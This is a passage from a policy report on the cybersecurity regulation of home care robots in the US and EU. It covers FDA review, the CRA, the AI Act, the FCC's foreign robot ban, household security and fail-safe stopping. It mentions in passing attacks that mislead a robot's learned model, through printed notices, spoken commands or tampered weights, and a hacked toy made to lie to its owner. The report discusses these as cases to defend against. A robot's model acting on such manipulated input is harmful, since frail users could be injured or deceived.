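The formula does not depend on the model, so the limit holds whatever the model does, provided the model cannot change the controller's settings. The FDA recommends checking that data from outside sources fall within safe limits and isolating critical functions so that they keep working when another part of the device is compromised. A robot maker could apply both recommendations by treating the model's output as untrusted data.

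Engineers can also test such a limit far more thoroughly than they can test the model. They can send the controller the most extreme commands it could receive and measure the arm's speed and force, without having to predict which picture or sentence might lead the model to issue those commands.

Some useful tasks, however, need a lot of force. Holding up a 50 kg person takes about 490 newtons, nearly five times the limit in the example. A robot that lifts people would need a second, stronger mode. If the model controlled when to use that mode, an attacker who manipulated the model could unlock the extra force.

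The FDA recommends also requiring a physical signal on devices that could harm someone if a false command got through. One example is a switch that works only while someone presses it. A carer could hold down such a switch on the robot during a lift. But this would exclude people who live alone and cannot press a switch, who may need the lift most. To serve them, a maker would need another way to confirm the person's consent, and would have to show that a voice from the television could not give a false confirmation.

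Releasing the switch during a lift must not make the robot drop the person. The safe response is probably to stop and hold them, or to lower them slowly. Force and speed limits also do little to protect against the robot's own weight. A humanoid that topples onto someone can injure them even if every motor is within its limit, so the file would need separate evidence of stability. This evidence would be much easier to provide for a low, wheeled robot.

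### Can a maker give assurance about open-ended behaviour?

Validation normally means showing that a device meets its specification. A robot that accepts any spoken request has no complete specification, and neither random testing nor inspecting the weights can rule out the worst case an attacker might find. On this view, no maker could honestly assure the FDA that such a robot is safe.

However, the FDA accepts that no device can be completely secure, and section 524B requires reasonable assurance rather than proof. The agency also has experience with machine learning. All 168 devices in Almarie and colleagues' study used it, but 125 were for radiology, where a program typically analyses one type of image for a stated purpose. That experience supports approving a model with a narrow job, but it is much less relevant to a robot that might be asked to cook, lift someone or explain a letter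 from the bank.

In August the FDA issued a discussion paper, announced in FDA (2026), on how to assess the risks of devices that use generative AI, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* calls the proposed approach "competency-based". The name suggests something like examining a trainee on a range of cases, since nobody could list every correct answer in advance.

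The paper also proposes judging a device by how independently it acts and how serious an error would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, supports the idea but wants the FDA to refine it. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice.

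A care robot would score differently on these two measures from one task to the next, because a mistake while lifting someone could kill them, while a mistake while fetching a newspaper matters little. Judging each task would make more sense than giving the whole robot a single score. The maker could submit full evidence for a list of risky tasks, such as steadying a person or bringing medicine, and use ordinary software to block any risky task that is not on the list. The robot could still attempt other requests under strict limits on force and speed.

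Physical limits are a reasonable but incomplete answer to the claim that nobody can assure open-ended behaviour. They do not stop a robot from handing over the wrong tablets, frightening someone with lies (as the altered Eiliko toy did), or ignoring a person who has fallen. Some of these failures need their own checks, such as matching a barcode before the robot hands over medicine. For conversation and neglect, there is no limit as simple as a maximum speed, so the maker would have to rely on testing and on a person who checks in.

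The maker would also have to be able to enforce the list of tasks in software that the model can't override. Deciding whether a request counts as "lifting" is easy if the robot must enter a stronger mode to lift. It is harder for cooking, because the same gentle movements can boil an egg or leave a pan burning, so a maker might have to exclude the stove altogether.

A maker that takes this approach may also have to wait longer for permission to sell. The 510(k) route requires a similar device already on the market, and there may be none for a robot that combines several kinds of care. The robot would then probably need the De Novo route, which is for new types of device with low or moderate risk. For machine learning devices authorised in 2024, the median review took 372 days through De Novo and 151 days through 510(k).

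## Which rules apply when a care robot is not a medical device?

A care robot that isn't legally a medical device falls under general laws on machinery, consumer products and cybersecurity. In the European Union, these laws will soon require much of what regulators already expect from medical device makers. In the United States, such laws require very little before sale, although a new rule bars many foreign-made models. Makers have a lot of influence over which laws apply, because the classification depends on what they claim the robot is for.

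### Intended use

US law defines a medical device as a machine or similar article intended for diagnosing, curing, treating, mitigating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body. The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) lists similar purposes and adds compensating for an injury or disability, so it covers many assistive robots.

Regulators determine a product's intended use mainly from the maker's labels, instructions and advertising. One customer's use of the product usually doesn't change that. Henry Evans used a Stretch robot to feed himself, but this did not turn every Stretch into a medical device. If Hello Robot advertised the Stretch as an eating aid for paralysed people, it probably would become one.

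### Three robots under the test

A robot arm that feeds people who can't use their hands is a medical device in the EU because it compensates for a disability. It is probably one in the US too, because FDA regulations have a category for products sold for medical purposes to help with eating, dressing and similar tasks. That category is in Class I, the lowest-risk class of device.

Most makers of Class I devices are exempt from filing a premarket submission. The security duties in section 524B apply only to makers that file one, so a feeding robot could be a medical device and still never go through the FDA's security review. The exemption does not cover products that use a fundamentally different technology from others in the category. A robot arm guided by a learned model is very different from a spoon with a thick handle, so the maker should check with the FDA before relying on the exemption.

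Companion robots are harder to classify. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) covers products that promote a healthy lifestyle. If such a product makes only wellness claims and poses a low risk, the agency does not intend to check whether it is a medical device or whether it complies with device rules. A companion robot sold to promote relaxation would qualify, but one sold to help treat an anxiety disorder would not. A maker can mention a disease if it words the claim carefully. One of the FDA's examples is software that tracks sleep, work and exercise, which "as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help living well with anxiety".

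A product fails the low-risk test if it pierces the skin, is an implant, or involves a technology that could endanger people without specific regulatory controls. None of these criteria explicitly covers hacking or the privacy of what users tell the product. A talking robot with security as weak as Eiliko's could therefore pass, even though an outsider could use it to frighten its owner. The FDA also notes that a product covered by the policy may not have been shown to be safe or effective.

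If the companion robot also measured its owner's pulse, it could suggest seeing a health professional about an unusual reading. To avoid being regulated as a medical device, though, it could not name a disease or give continuing alerts for managing one. In the EU, a robot sold purely for companionship probably falls outside the MDR, whereas one sold to relieve the symptoms of dementia falls inside it.

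A general home humanoid such as NEO is the simplest case for now, because 1X sells it for housework, which makes it a consumer product in both places. That could change if 1X pursues its long-term aim of helping elderly or disabled people and starts advertising NEO for that purpose. The wellness policy would be unlikely to cover a humanoid that lifts people, since lifting is not low risk and the FDA already regulates patient lifts. Meanwhile, a daughter who buys NEO to do the laundry can still ask it to steady her father, and no regulator will have assessed it for that.

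### Medical robots in Europe

The MDR has applied since May 2021 and contains some security requirements. Makers must follow current good practice in software development, including information security. They must protect devices as far as possible against unauthorised access that could stop the devices working as intended. They must also tell users what network and security measures a device needs.

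In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the MDR. The main purpose is to cut the burden on makers, but Osborne Clarke's *Revised EU medtech regulations proposal sharpens software and cybersecurity rules* (2026) describes two changes that would tighten security. Makers would have to reduce risks to a device's data and availability, including risks from updates and network connections. They would also have to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in a device, and severe incidents that affect its security, within 30 days. The reports would go through Eudamed, the EU's medical device database, to national cybersecurity teams and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

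The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament's health committee has approved it with changes but kept most of the original text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament planned to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). At the start of that month, neither the Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had adopted its position. The two must still agree on a final text.

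### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) is the EU's general law on the security of connected products. It excludes devices that the MDR covers, so it applies to NEO and to a robot sold for companionship, but not to a feeding robot sold as a medical device.

Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* gives the deadlines:

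- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem
- a full notification within 72 hours
- a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident.

The maker files each report once, on a platform run by ENISA. In *Get Ready*, Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues at the law firm Skadden explain that the duty covers products already on sale and the cloud services they need to work. It therefore covers a robot's server. The maker must also tell affected users how they can protect themselves. Most reports stay confidential, but national teams can warn users if the maker does not do so in time.

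Makers would have had to report few of the published robot flaws as actively exploited vulnerabilities. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it, and researchers such as tokay0 and Azdoufal are not malicious. This definition makes sense for a 24-hour deadline, because regulators would otherwise receive an urgent warning every time a researcher demonstrated a flaw. But it also means that a maker can know about a serious flaw for months without having to report it.

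The reporting form suits learned models better than the CVE system does, because the form doesn't require a CVE identifier. If a criminal used a printed notice to make a fleet of robots misbehave, the maker could report it without first settling whether the flaw deserves a CVE. The maker would still have to realise that somebody had caused the failures on purpose.

The CRA does not require makers to fix the flaws they report until 11 December 2027, when the rest of the law takes effect. From then on, makers will have to:

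- assess the security risks of their products and design the products to address them
- accept reports of flaws through a coordinated disclosure policy
- keep an SBOM
- provide free security updates during a support period, normally at least five years.

These duties will not cover a robot sold before that date unless the maker later modifies it substantially. Retraining its model could count as a substantial modification if this affected the robot's security, but an ordinary security patch would not. In the meantime, narrower EU rules on radio equipment, in force since August 2025, require many internet-connected products to protect networks and personal data. Those rules also exclude medical devices.

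If the MDR proposal passes unchanged, the maker of a housework robot will have 24 hours to report that criminals are exploiting a flaw, while the maker of a feeding robot will have 30 days. The Commission wants to spare device makers from reporting the same event twice, since they already have to report serious incidents under the MDR, usually within 15 days. That justifies using one database, but not giving makers of feeding robots a deadline 30 times longer.

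### The Machinery Regulation and the AI Act

The CRA focuses on whether outsiders can interfere with a product. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers the danger a machine could pose to people nearby. Under that regulation, connecting a machine to a remote device must not create a dangerous situation. The maker must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption, and the machine must record interventions in that software. Its control system must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to make the machine dangerous.

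The corruption rules would cover an attack that replaced a robot's weights. They fit an attack that uses a misleading notice poorly, because the notice leaves every file unchanged. The broader duty to withstand malicious attempts could still apply, because researchers have published enough of these attacks to make them foreseeable. The regulation also prohibits machines with self-evolving behaviour from acting outside their defined task and movement space. This limit is useful for a feeding arm but hard to apply to a humanoid whose maker promises that it can do any task.

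The regulation excludes some electrical household appliances that other EU laws cover. A maker might argue that a housework robot is an appliance, like a washing machine. The argument looks weak for a 30 kg humanoid that walks among people, but regulators have had few such products to consider.

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws that lists attacks on learned models. It requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems to address poisoned training data, tampered models and inputs designed to mislead a model. AI in a medical device is high-risk if an outside body must assess the device. Under the Act's original text, the same applies to AI that serves as a safety component in certain machines.

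When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, these duties were due to apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. The Commission later proposed a delay to 2 August 2028 at the latest, and EU legislators reached a deal on its package of changes in May 2026. Makers can reasonably plan for the later date. According to the industry body MedTech Europe's *MedTech Monthly* (2026), the deal keeps medical technology under the high-risk requirements. The group had wanted device law to cover AI instead, and it is now arguing for this in the MDR negotiations. The rules for home robots are less settled because they depend on how the final text divides requirements between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation.

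Two parts of the EU AI Act apply to companion robots whether or not the robots are high-risk. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that exploits people's age or disability to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Since August 2026, makers have had to ensure that people know they are interacting with an AI system unless this is obvious, which it may not be to a person with dementia.

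### What ISO 13482 says about security

Laws such as the Machinery Regulation set general aims, and technical standards supply the detail. The main safety standard for care robots that are not medical devices is ISO 13482, from the International Organization for Standardization. The published edition, from 2014, has no clause on cybersecurity.

The second edition of ISO's safety standard for service robots would add a clause on cybersecurity and data protection. The draft that member bodies voted on, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), lists these topics among its main changes. The clause covers data privacy, access control and the stability of the robot's operation, but it takes up only about one of the draft's more than 120 pages. In June 2026, ISO still listed the new edition as a final draft awaiting approval.

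The draft standard covers stationary, mobile and wearable service robots, but not medical devices, toys or cleaning robots. It applies to an arm that one maker sells to serve drinks at home, but not to the same arm if another maker sells it as a medical eating aid. A robot with several intended uses is covered if any of them is within scope, so a maker can't avoid the standard by adding a vacuum attachment.

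The rest of the draft may protect people from attacks more than the cybersecurity clause does. It includes requirements for stopping the robot safely, addressing the hazards of autonomous decisions, and limiting speed and force. Speed and force limits help protect people whether an intruder or a bug makes the robot behave dangerously.

ISO standards are voluntary, but the draft includes an annex on its relationship to the Machinery Regulation. If the EU formally adopts the standard under that regulation, regulators will presume that a robot built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Most makers would then have a strong commercial reason to follow it.

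### What binds a home robot in the United States

No general federal law requires makers of home robots to show that their robots are secure before selling them, but several agencies can act after something goes wrong.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees consumer products, but generally not medical devices. A company must tell the CPSC within 24 hours of learning about a defect that could create a substantial hazard. A flaw that let strangers drive a humanoid robot into people would probably qualify, but a leak of camera footage would not, because the CPSC deals with physical injury.

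The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) handles privacy and can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2023 it brought a case against Ring, Amazon's home camera company, over staff access to customers' videos and weak protection against hackers. A robot maker that promised good security and failed to provide it could face a similar case. The FTC usually intervenes after customers have been harmed.

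California has required "reasonable" security in connected devices since 2020. If people can log in to a device from outside a local network, the maker can meet the requirement by giving each unit its own password or making the owner set a new one. This would rule out default passwords like those in MiR's user guides. It would not require a maker to issue patches, accept reports from researchers or keep its cloud service running.

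### The FCC's ban on new foreign robots

One federal rule does apply to home robots before sale. Most electronic products need authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before a company can import or sell them in the United States. On 28 July 2026, the FCC (2026) stopped authorising new models of foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices". It had to do so because a group of national security agencies had decided that these robots posed an unacceptable risk.

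The FCC's definition covers ground robots that can move around, weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), sense their surroundings and connect to a network. It includes humanoids, robot dogs and robot vacuums, but probably not a tabletop companion such as ElliQ, which can't travel. FDA-regulated devices are exempt, so intended use matters here too. Tom's Hardware's *FCC robot ban covers any ground robot over 4.4 pounds* gives powered wheelchairs as an example of an exempt device.

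The ban applies regardless of the company's nationality. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains that a robot counts as foreign-produced unless it is made in the United States and domestic components make up more than 65% of its total component cost. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. Suppose an American company builds a robot in Ohio from $12,000 of parts, including $4,500 of imported motors and sensors. Its domestic share is 62.5%, so the ban covers it. Motors from Japan, a US ally, lower the domestic share as much as motors from China.

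This could affect even Hello Robot, a Californian company. Its Stretch 4 robot went on sale for research without being certified to meet US limits on radio emissions. If it still had no FCC authorisation on 28 July, it counts as a new model, and the company must either pass the domestic parts test or apply for an exemption.

The Department of War can grant exemptions, which the FCC calls Conditional Approvals, to makers that apply by 1 January 2028. The first went to four Husqvarna robot lawnmowers in September, according to Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots*. Applicants must describe their plans for hiring, factory space and investment in the United States. The law firm K&L Gates, in *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), concludes that the process looks more like a commitment to manufacture in the country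 than a purely technical security audit.

#### Origin or conduct?

The FCC's rule and the CRA apply to the same kind of product. The CRA governs how makers from any country build, repair and report on their products, while the FCC's ban depends on where a company makes a robot and buys its parts. The ban would not stop the sale of an American robot that passes the parts test but has a default password and no update system.

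The best argument for a rule on origin is that good security practice doesn't help if the maker is the threat. A maker that can send its robots a patch can also send them a harmful update, and the robots will accept it because the signature is genuine. A hostile government could pressure the maker to do this. Emerson Alden of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the ban, argues in *Did the FCC just ban foreign robots* that storing data in the United States would not solve the problem, because the maker could still withhold updates, switch the robots off or take control of them. Alden also argues that acting now is much cheaper than replacing millions of robots later, as countries have had to replace foreign telecoms equipment.

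The agencies cited three incidents as evidence: the flaws in DJI's vacuums, the 2025 Unitree exploit, and what K&L Gates describes as a report of a possible pre-installed backdoor in foreign robot dogs. Outside researchers found the first two, which were ordinary mistakes that a maker in any country could make. For example, Ghost Robotics, whose robot dog accepted commands without a login, is based in Philadelphia. Only the third incident comes close to the threat that a rule on origin addresses.

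The ban also doesn't fix the known flaws. It doesn't affect robots that people already own, and shops can still sell models that the FCC authorised earlier, including Unitree's G1. FCC rules now prevent makers from modifying authorised equipment on the banned list, which would have blocked security patches and could have made those robots less secure. The FCC has waived this rule until at least 1 January 2029 for software updates that reduce harm to consumers, but the waiver does not cover hardware. Unitree needs new hardware to fix the G1's radio flaw, and the ban would also keep that hardware out of American shops.

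Buyers may pay more as well. About 15,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025, according to ABC News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026). Two Chinese companies, Unitree and AGIBOT, shipped more than 5,000 each, while American makers such as Tesla and Figure AI shipped a few hundred at most. An analyst at Morningstar said the ban would protect American developers from price competition without materially slowing China's progress. Critics point out that the American industry for robot parts is underdeveloped. Alden replies that Conditional Approvals can help domestic makers get through the shortage, and that researchers can still import up to 4,000 units of each foreign model for testing. The FCC has proposed cutting that limit to 40, a change Alden supports.

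Neither kind of rule can replace the other, but the evidence so far suggests that a rule on how makers handle flaws would do more good for people who depend on care robots, because nearly all the published flaws came from carelessness. The FCC may be moving slightly in that direction with its proposal that makers disclose the hardware and software components of their products, much as the FDA requires with a software bill of materials (SBOM).

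### One robot, two advertisements

Suppose two companies sell the same wheeled robot arm, running the same learned model. The first advertises it as an eating aid for people with limited arm movement. The second advertises it as a home helper that serves food and clears the table. Assume the first company needs to make an FDA submission.

| | Sold as an eating aid | Sold as a home helper |
|---|---|---|
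| US, before sale | FDA submission with a security file | No security review |
| US, if foreign-made | Exempt from the FCC's ban | Barred if it is a new model without a Conditional Approval |
| US, dangerous flaw | Corrections reported to the FDA, which classifies recalls | Substantial hazards reported to the CPSC |
| EU, security of the design | MDR now | Radio equipment rules now, Machinery Regulation from January 2027, CRA from December 2027 |
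| EU, criminals exploit a flaw | MDR report if it could cause serious harm; a 30-day report under the proposal | Reports within 24 and 72 hours, then a final report |
| EU, safety standard | Outside ISO 13482 | Within ISO 13482 |

The two arms can injure a person in the same ways. In the EU, both makers will have substantial security duties by the end of 2027, so how they describe their arms will matter less than it does now, except for the reporting deadlines. In the United States it will still matter a lot. An American company can avoid the FDA's security review by leaving disability out of its advertising, and disabled people may buy the robot anyway. A foreign company has the opposite incentive, because a medical claim would exempt its robot from the ban, though the FDA would then regulate it.

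## Who keeps a device secure in the home?

Hospital staff and device makers share the work of keeping medical devices secure. At home, the hospital's part falls to the patient or a relative, who rarely has the training or tools for it. A household with a care robot will have the same problem, and the person who spends the most time with the robot may be the least able to keep it secure.

### The hospital's half of the work

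The FDA expects makers to watch for new risks in their devices, and it expects hospitals to protect their own networks. Hospitals usually start with an inventory. Clinical engineers, who maintain the medical equipment, record what the hospital owns and where it is, so they can quickly find the devices that a warning covers, such as pumps.

IT staff can also put devices on a separate network. The FDA recommended this in January 2020 for GE Healthcare equipment that collects readings from patient monitors. An intruder could have interfered with the monitors' alarms. According to *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*, the attack might have looked like normal network traffic.

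Hospitals also exchange warnings. Health-ISAC, an information-sharing body for healthcare, has a device security council in which 331 volunteers from 49 device makers have worked with 64 healthcare organisations. The FDA refers hospitals to a playbook on preparing for incidents that affect devices across a whole region. Many hospitals do all this imperfectly, and some run devices too old to patch, but someone at the hospital is responsible for keeping devices secure.

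| Task | In a well-run hospital | In a typical home |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what is connected | Clinical engineers keep an inventory | The family may not know the robot's software version |
| Separating devices | Devices have their own network | The robot shares the Wi-Fi with laptops and the television |
| Noticing odd behaviour | IT staff monitor network traffic | The person receiving care may notice |
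| Hearing about flaws | Staff follow alerts from the FDA, CISA and Health-ISAC | The maker emails whoever opened the account |
| Responding | Staff follow a plan | A relative improvises |

A robot maker could take on much of the household's share of the security work. It can check the software version of every connected robot and check its own servers for unusual commands. But it can't see the rest of the home network, and if someone has broken into its servers, its monitoring may be unreliable.

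### What users of home devices have to do

In 2019 the FDA told people waiting to replace their MiniMed insulin pumps to keep the pump with them, keep its serial number private, respond to its alerts and check their blood sugar often. A sample notice for a fictional pump in the FDA's *Best Practices for Communicating Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities to Patients* (2021) also tells users to cancel any dose they did not request. These steps depend on someone who is alert and can reach the buttons.

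The FDA has given users of different devices opposite instructions. In 2017 it told heart patients to keep their Merlin@home transmitters connected, because St. Jude Medical was sending a security patch through them. In 2025 it told users of Contec monitors to disconnect them from the network. A family that had learned from one notice to unplug a suspicious device could miss the repair for another.

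Little of this would protect a care robot's user. Keeping a pump close helps because the attacker has to be nearby, but someone who breaks into a robot maker's server can reach the robot from anywhere. A pump user can also cancel a dose with a button, while a frail person cannot push away a 30 kg humanoid.

### How patients respond to security notices

Security notices are written for people who know more about their devices than many patients do. In Cleveland Clinic's *Patients Know Less Than They Think About Their CIEDs, Survey Finds*, most heart device patients felt they understood their implant, but most also fell short on at least two of seven basic questions about it. In the focus groups in *Patient perspectives on the need for implanted device information*, patients generally lacked information about their implants and knew of no plan for follow-up if a problem developed.

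Patients may not learn about device security from their clinicians. Jackson and Rahman (2019), in *Exploring Challenges and Opportunities in Cybersecurity Risk and Threat Communications*, interviewed 16 American specialists who worked with heart patients on home monitoring. Fourteen described a lack of communication about security. The specialists tended to respond to questions rather than raise the subject, and news coverage often prompted the conversation.

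In the largest experiment, Thompson, Sweet and colleagues (*Beyond Clinical Risk*, 2026) asked 2,666 people in the United States to imagine needing a pacemaker and to choose one with or without an internet connection, which lets doctors monitor the device remotely. About 66% preferred the connected model. The team then told everyone that researchers had found a vulnerability in that model, and asked whether they would have the connection switched off at a short appointment.

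People were almost evenly split on whether they would disconnect a device after a notice about a security flaw, with 44.9% likely to and 44.5% unlikely to. Of the things that varied between notices, the kind of harm mattered most. When the flaw threatened private data, 31.2% were likely to disconnect, compared with 52.7% when it threatened physical safety. Whether the notice came from a doctor, the FDA or the maker made no clear difference, and neither did its length. Detailed notices increased people's confidence in the device's security, especially when they came from the FDA.

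People also tended to stick with their first choice. Of those who had preferred the unconnected pacemaker, 82.1% were likely to disconnect, while 61.4% of those who had preferred the connected one were unlikely to. A family that has paid $20,000 for a robot and reorganised its day around it will probably be at least as reluctant to switch it off. Some participants doubted that a hacker would bother with them. Their doubt is reasonable if the attacker has to pick a victim, but one flaw in a server can expose every customer at once.

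The participants made these decisions about an imaginary illness. Only 161 of them had ever had a prescribed medical device and only 44 were 75 or older, so the results are weak evidence about the people most likely to need a care robot.

There is less evidence of what patients did. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites a study in which 25% of patients received the St. Jude pacemaker update at their next clinic visit, with no pacing failures. The FDA had left the decision to patients and their doctors, so the other 75% were not necessarily careless.

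Fear of hacking can also do harm. In *Contemporary Diabetes Technology and the Patient Experience*, some people with diabetes preferred devices that work without a phone, or considered giving up certain devices, because they worried about hacking and privacy. One woman in her sixties wrote that she would never use a glucose monitor that required her phone. A badly written warning could drive people away from a device whose benefits far outweigh its security risk.

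### Writing a notice people can use

Vulnerability notices have traditionally been technical documents for security staff, as the Health Sector Coordinating Council (2023) acknowledges in its toolkit for explaining them to others. The FDA's 2021 paper, which is advisory, recommends putting the risk and the action to take near the top of a notice. If patients don't need to do anything, the notice should state that, or they may think instructions are missing. It should also explain whether a step removes the risk or only reduces it.

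The wording of security messages also matters. When the FDA tested some, readers mistook a vulnerability's name for a device's. The FDA prefers "no known exploits" to "no exploits" because attacks may go undetected. It also suggests explaining what any CVSS score means for patients.

The participants trusted email and text messages, but some thought that warnings on social media looked like spam. People who get used to receiving texts from a device company may also trust texts from a fraudster. The FDA suggests adding a reminder not to share personal information by text.

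A useful notice about a care robot could be very short: "Your robot may bring the wrong tablets. Until we repair it, get your tablets yourself or ask a carer. You can still use the robot for help with walking." The owner would then know which task needs other help, which a description of the flaw in the vision-language-action model would not make clear.

### Dementia and the person who holds the account

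Even a clear notice may reach the wrong person. Suppose a man with dementia lives alone with a robot, his daughter manages its account from another city, and a paid carer visits each morning. The maker emails the notice to the daughter, so the carer, who could move the tablets out of the robot's reach, learns of it only if the daughter passes it on.

The maker could ask for a second contact who is regularly in the home and keep contacting both until one confirms they have acted. The daughter could give the carer a separate login with fewer permissions, then cancel it when the carer leaves. Sharing one password would be easier, but former carers could still use it, and nobody could tell who had changed a setting.

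Warnings about the robot should not come only from the robot. An intruder who controls its speech could tell the man that everything is fine, or instruct him to read out his bank details, much as a researcher made an Eiliko toy lie. A phone call from someone he knows and a printed card for visitors would be safer.

The daughter controls the account, so she can accept an update or let a stranger operate the robot, but her father is the one on camera. If he can still understand a simple explanation, she should ask for his consent, and he should be able to refuse a session in the bathroom even if she has approved it.

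### Remote operators

The first buyers of 1X's NEO robot must agree to let company employees control it and see into their homes through its cameras, according to Ynetnews' *NEO*. Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, says the company needs the data to improve the product. Компьютерра described NEO in October as still dependent on remote operators, and 1X has not specified which functions will work without them, according to OODA Loop's *1x neo household robot set to launch by the end of 2026*.

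1X has described several controls for owners. They choose when an operator may connect and list difficult tasks for the operator, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. They can also put rooms off-limits, have the system blur people in the picture, and block any session they have not approved, The Jerusalem Post reports. Rings on the robot's ears light up during remote control, according to Gadget Review's *This $20,000 Robot Lets Remote Operators Watch You Through Its Eyes*. Børnich concedes that a security breach is always possible.

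These controls are sensible for housework but would work less well for personal care. An operator who sees only a blur would struggle to help someone out of the bath safely. The lights help only if the person can see them and remembers what they mean. An intruder who controlled the robot's software might also be able to keep the lights off, unless 1X has wired them directly to the remote link.

It is unclear what record of each session owners get. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) require buyers to consent to its *Privacy Policy* (2025). That policy mostly covers website visits, orders and marketing, and does not mention the robot's cameras, its operators or any log of their sessions. Buyers may receive fuller terms with the robot.

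A care robot's log should show who connected, when and why, whether they recorded anything, and which movements they commanded. Operators should not be able to edit the log. If a daughter found a bruise on her father's arm, she could then check whether a person or the learned model had been moving the robot.

TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* reports divided opinions in a poll of the site's WhatsApp followers about a robot that learns from data gathered in users' homes. Of the 870 who replied, 340 called it awful and a total breach of privacy, while 48 were happy to allow the training. People chose whether to answer, so the figures do not represent the public.

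Medicine offers a more cautious model of remote operation. *Cloud Follow-Up in Patients With Cardiovascular Implantable Electronic Devices* describes specialists in China who tested patients' heart implants over a 5G link while medical staff stayed with the patient. If the signal is lost during one test, the equipment stops the test and restores the original settings, just as it would if the specialist released the button. If the patient's heart needs help in the meantime, the on-site staff can switch on emergency pacing.

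A home robot's remote link could use the same rule, but there may be no one on site, and a robot halfway through a lift has no original settings to restore.

### When the maker closes

In December 2024 the company Embodied told customers that it was shutting down and that its Moxie companion robots for children would probably stop working within days. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reports that parents had paid several hundred dollars for one. Moxie depended on Embodied's servers for its language models and a filter that kept conversations suitable for children, as HotHardware's *AI Robot Maker Pulls The Plug* explains. Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye* describes an owner telling her Moxie that she loved it, in what she thought might be their last conversation.

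In a letter to owners, *OpenMoxie Release*, Embodied then offered a partial solution, software that would let them run the robot from their own equipment. The company said its servers would close by 30 January. Owners first had to install a final update, which could take an hour. The robot would stop working for anyone who missed the update or did not set up OpenMoxie.

The letter promised no technical support, patches or guarantee of security, and it referred people with questions to a Reddit group. Owners who kept their robots running were in effect responsible for securing them.

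Users of the MiniMed pumps that Medtronic could not patch in 2019 were better off than people whose device maker has closed, because Medtronic was still in business and they could follow the FDA's advice while they waited for a replacement. The FDA asks makers to tell buyers when support will end, but it cannot get patches from a company that has no staff left.

Before selling a care robot, a maker could set aside money to keep its servers running for a fixed notice period, and design the most essential tasks to work without the servers. It should also plan what will happen to the keys that sign its updates, because whoever buys those keys can send new software to robots in people's homes. Customers' data may be sold too, since policies like 1X's allow the company to transfer personal information in a bankruptcy or sale, and a buyer might want the data but not want to support the robots.

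### When the robot has to stop

Hospitals prepare for computer failures with downtime procedures, which usually include paper records, printed phone numbers and a decision about which patients to send elsewhere. Texas Public Radio describes a simulated cyberattack that a doctor had not been warned about. The doctor was treating a stroke patient, and the one test that could guide the treatment was offline. The hospital had to transfer the patient, losing time while brain cells died.

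Doctors commonly advise people with insulin pumps to keep syringes or insulin pens at home in case the pump fails. A household with a care robot needs a similar backup for each task the robot does. The table lists suggestions for what the robot should do if it loses its connection or has to shut down.

| Task under way | What the robot should do | What the person needs next |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching or tidying | Put the object down and stand clear of doorways | Nothing urgent |
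| Bringing medicine | Keep hold of it and stop | Someone to check and give the dose |
| Feeding | Move the spoon slowly away from the mouth | Someone to watch for choking and finish the meal |
| Steadying a walk | Stay upright as a support, then guide the person to the nearest seat | Help with the rest of the journey |
| Lifting | Lower the person onto the nearest safe bed or chair | Another way to move, such as a hoist and a carer |

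Cutting the power is safe only for the first two tasks. If a robot's arms went limp while it held someone half a metre above the floor, the person would land about 0.3 seconds later at roughly 3 metres per second. Brakes that lock when the power fails would prevent the fall, but being stuck in a robot's arms can become dangerous too, especially for someone who has trouble breathing. During a meal, a frozen arm could leave a spoon in the mouth of a person who can't turn away.

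The robot should therefore start a lift only if it can finish without the network. It would need enough battery, a clear place to put the person down, and an onboard model or controller that can complete the movement. Refusing to start will sometimes leave a person waiting in bed, which is unpleasant but much safer than stopping halfway.

A suspected intruder makes this harder, because nobody can trust the robot to finish the task. The separate controller that limits its speed and force should be able to lower the person without the learned model. A carer also needs a manual release that lowers the arms gradually, like those on many powered patient hoists. Once the person is safe, anyone in the home should be able to cut the robot's power with a physical switch.

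The household should call emergency services first if the person is hurt, trapped or struggling to breathe. Otherwise it should call whoever can get there soonest, such as a neighbour with a key, and then the maker, which can investigate the robot but can't physically help the person. The household should keep these numbers on paper, since the app may have failed too. A person living alone also needs an alarm pendant with its own mobile connection, because a robot that has lost its network can't call for help.

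An outage at the maker would affect many homes at once. If a care agency had 60 clients whose robots all stopped, and four spare carers who each needed half an hour per visit, including travel, visiting everyone would take seven and a half hours. The agency should decide in advance who comes first, probably starting with people who cannot get out of bed alone.

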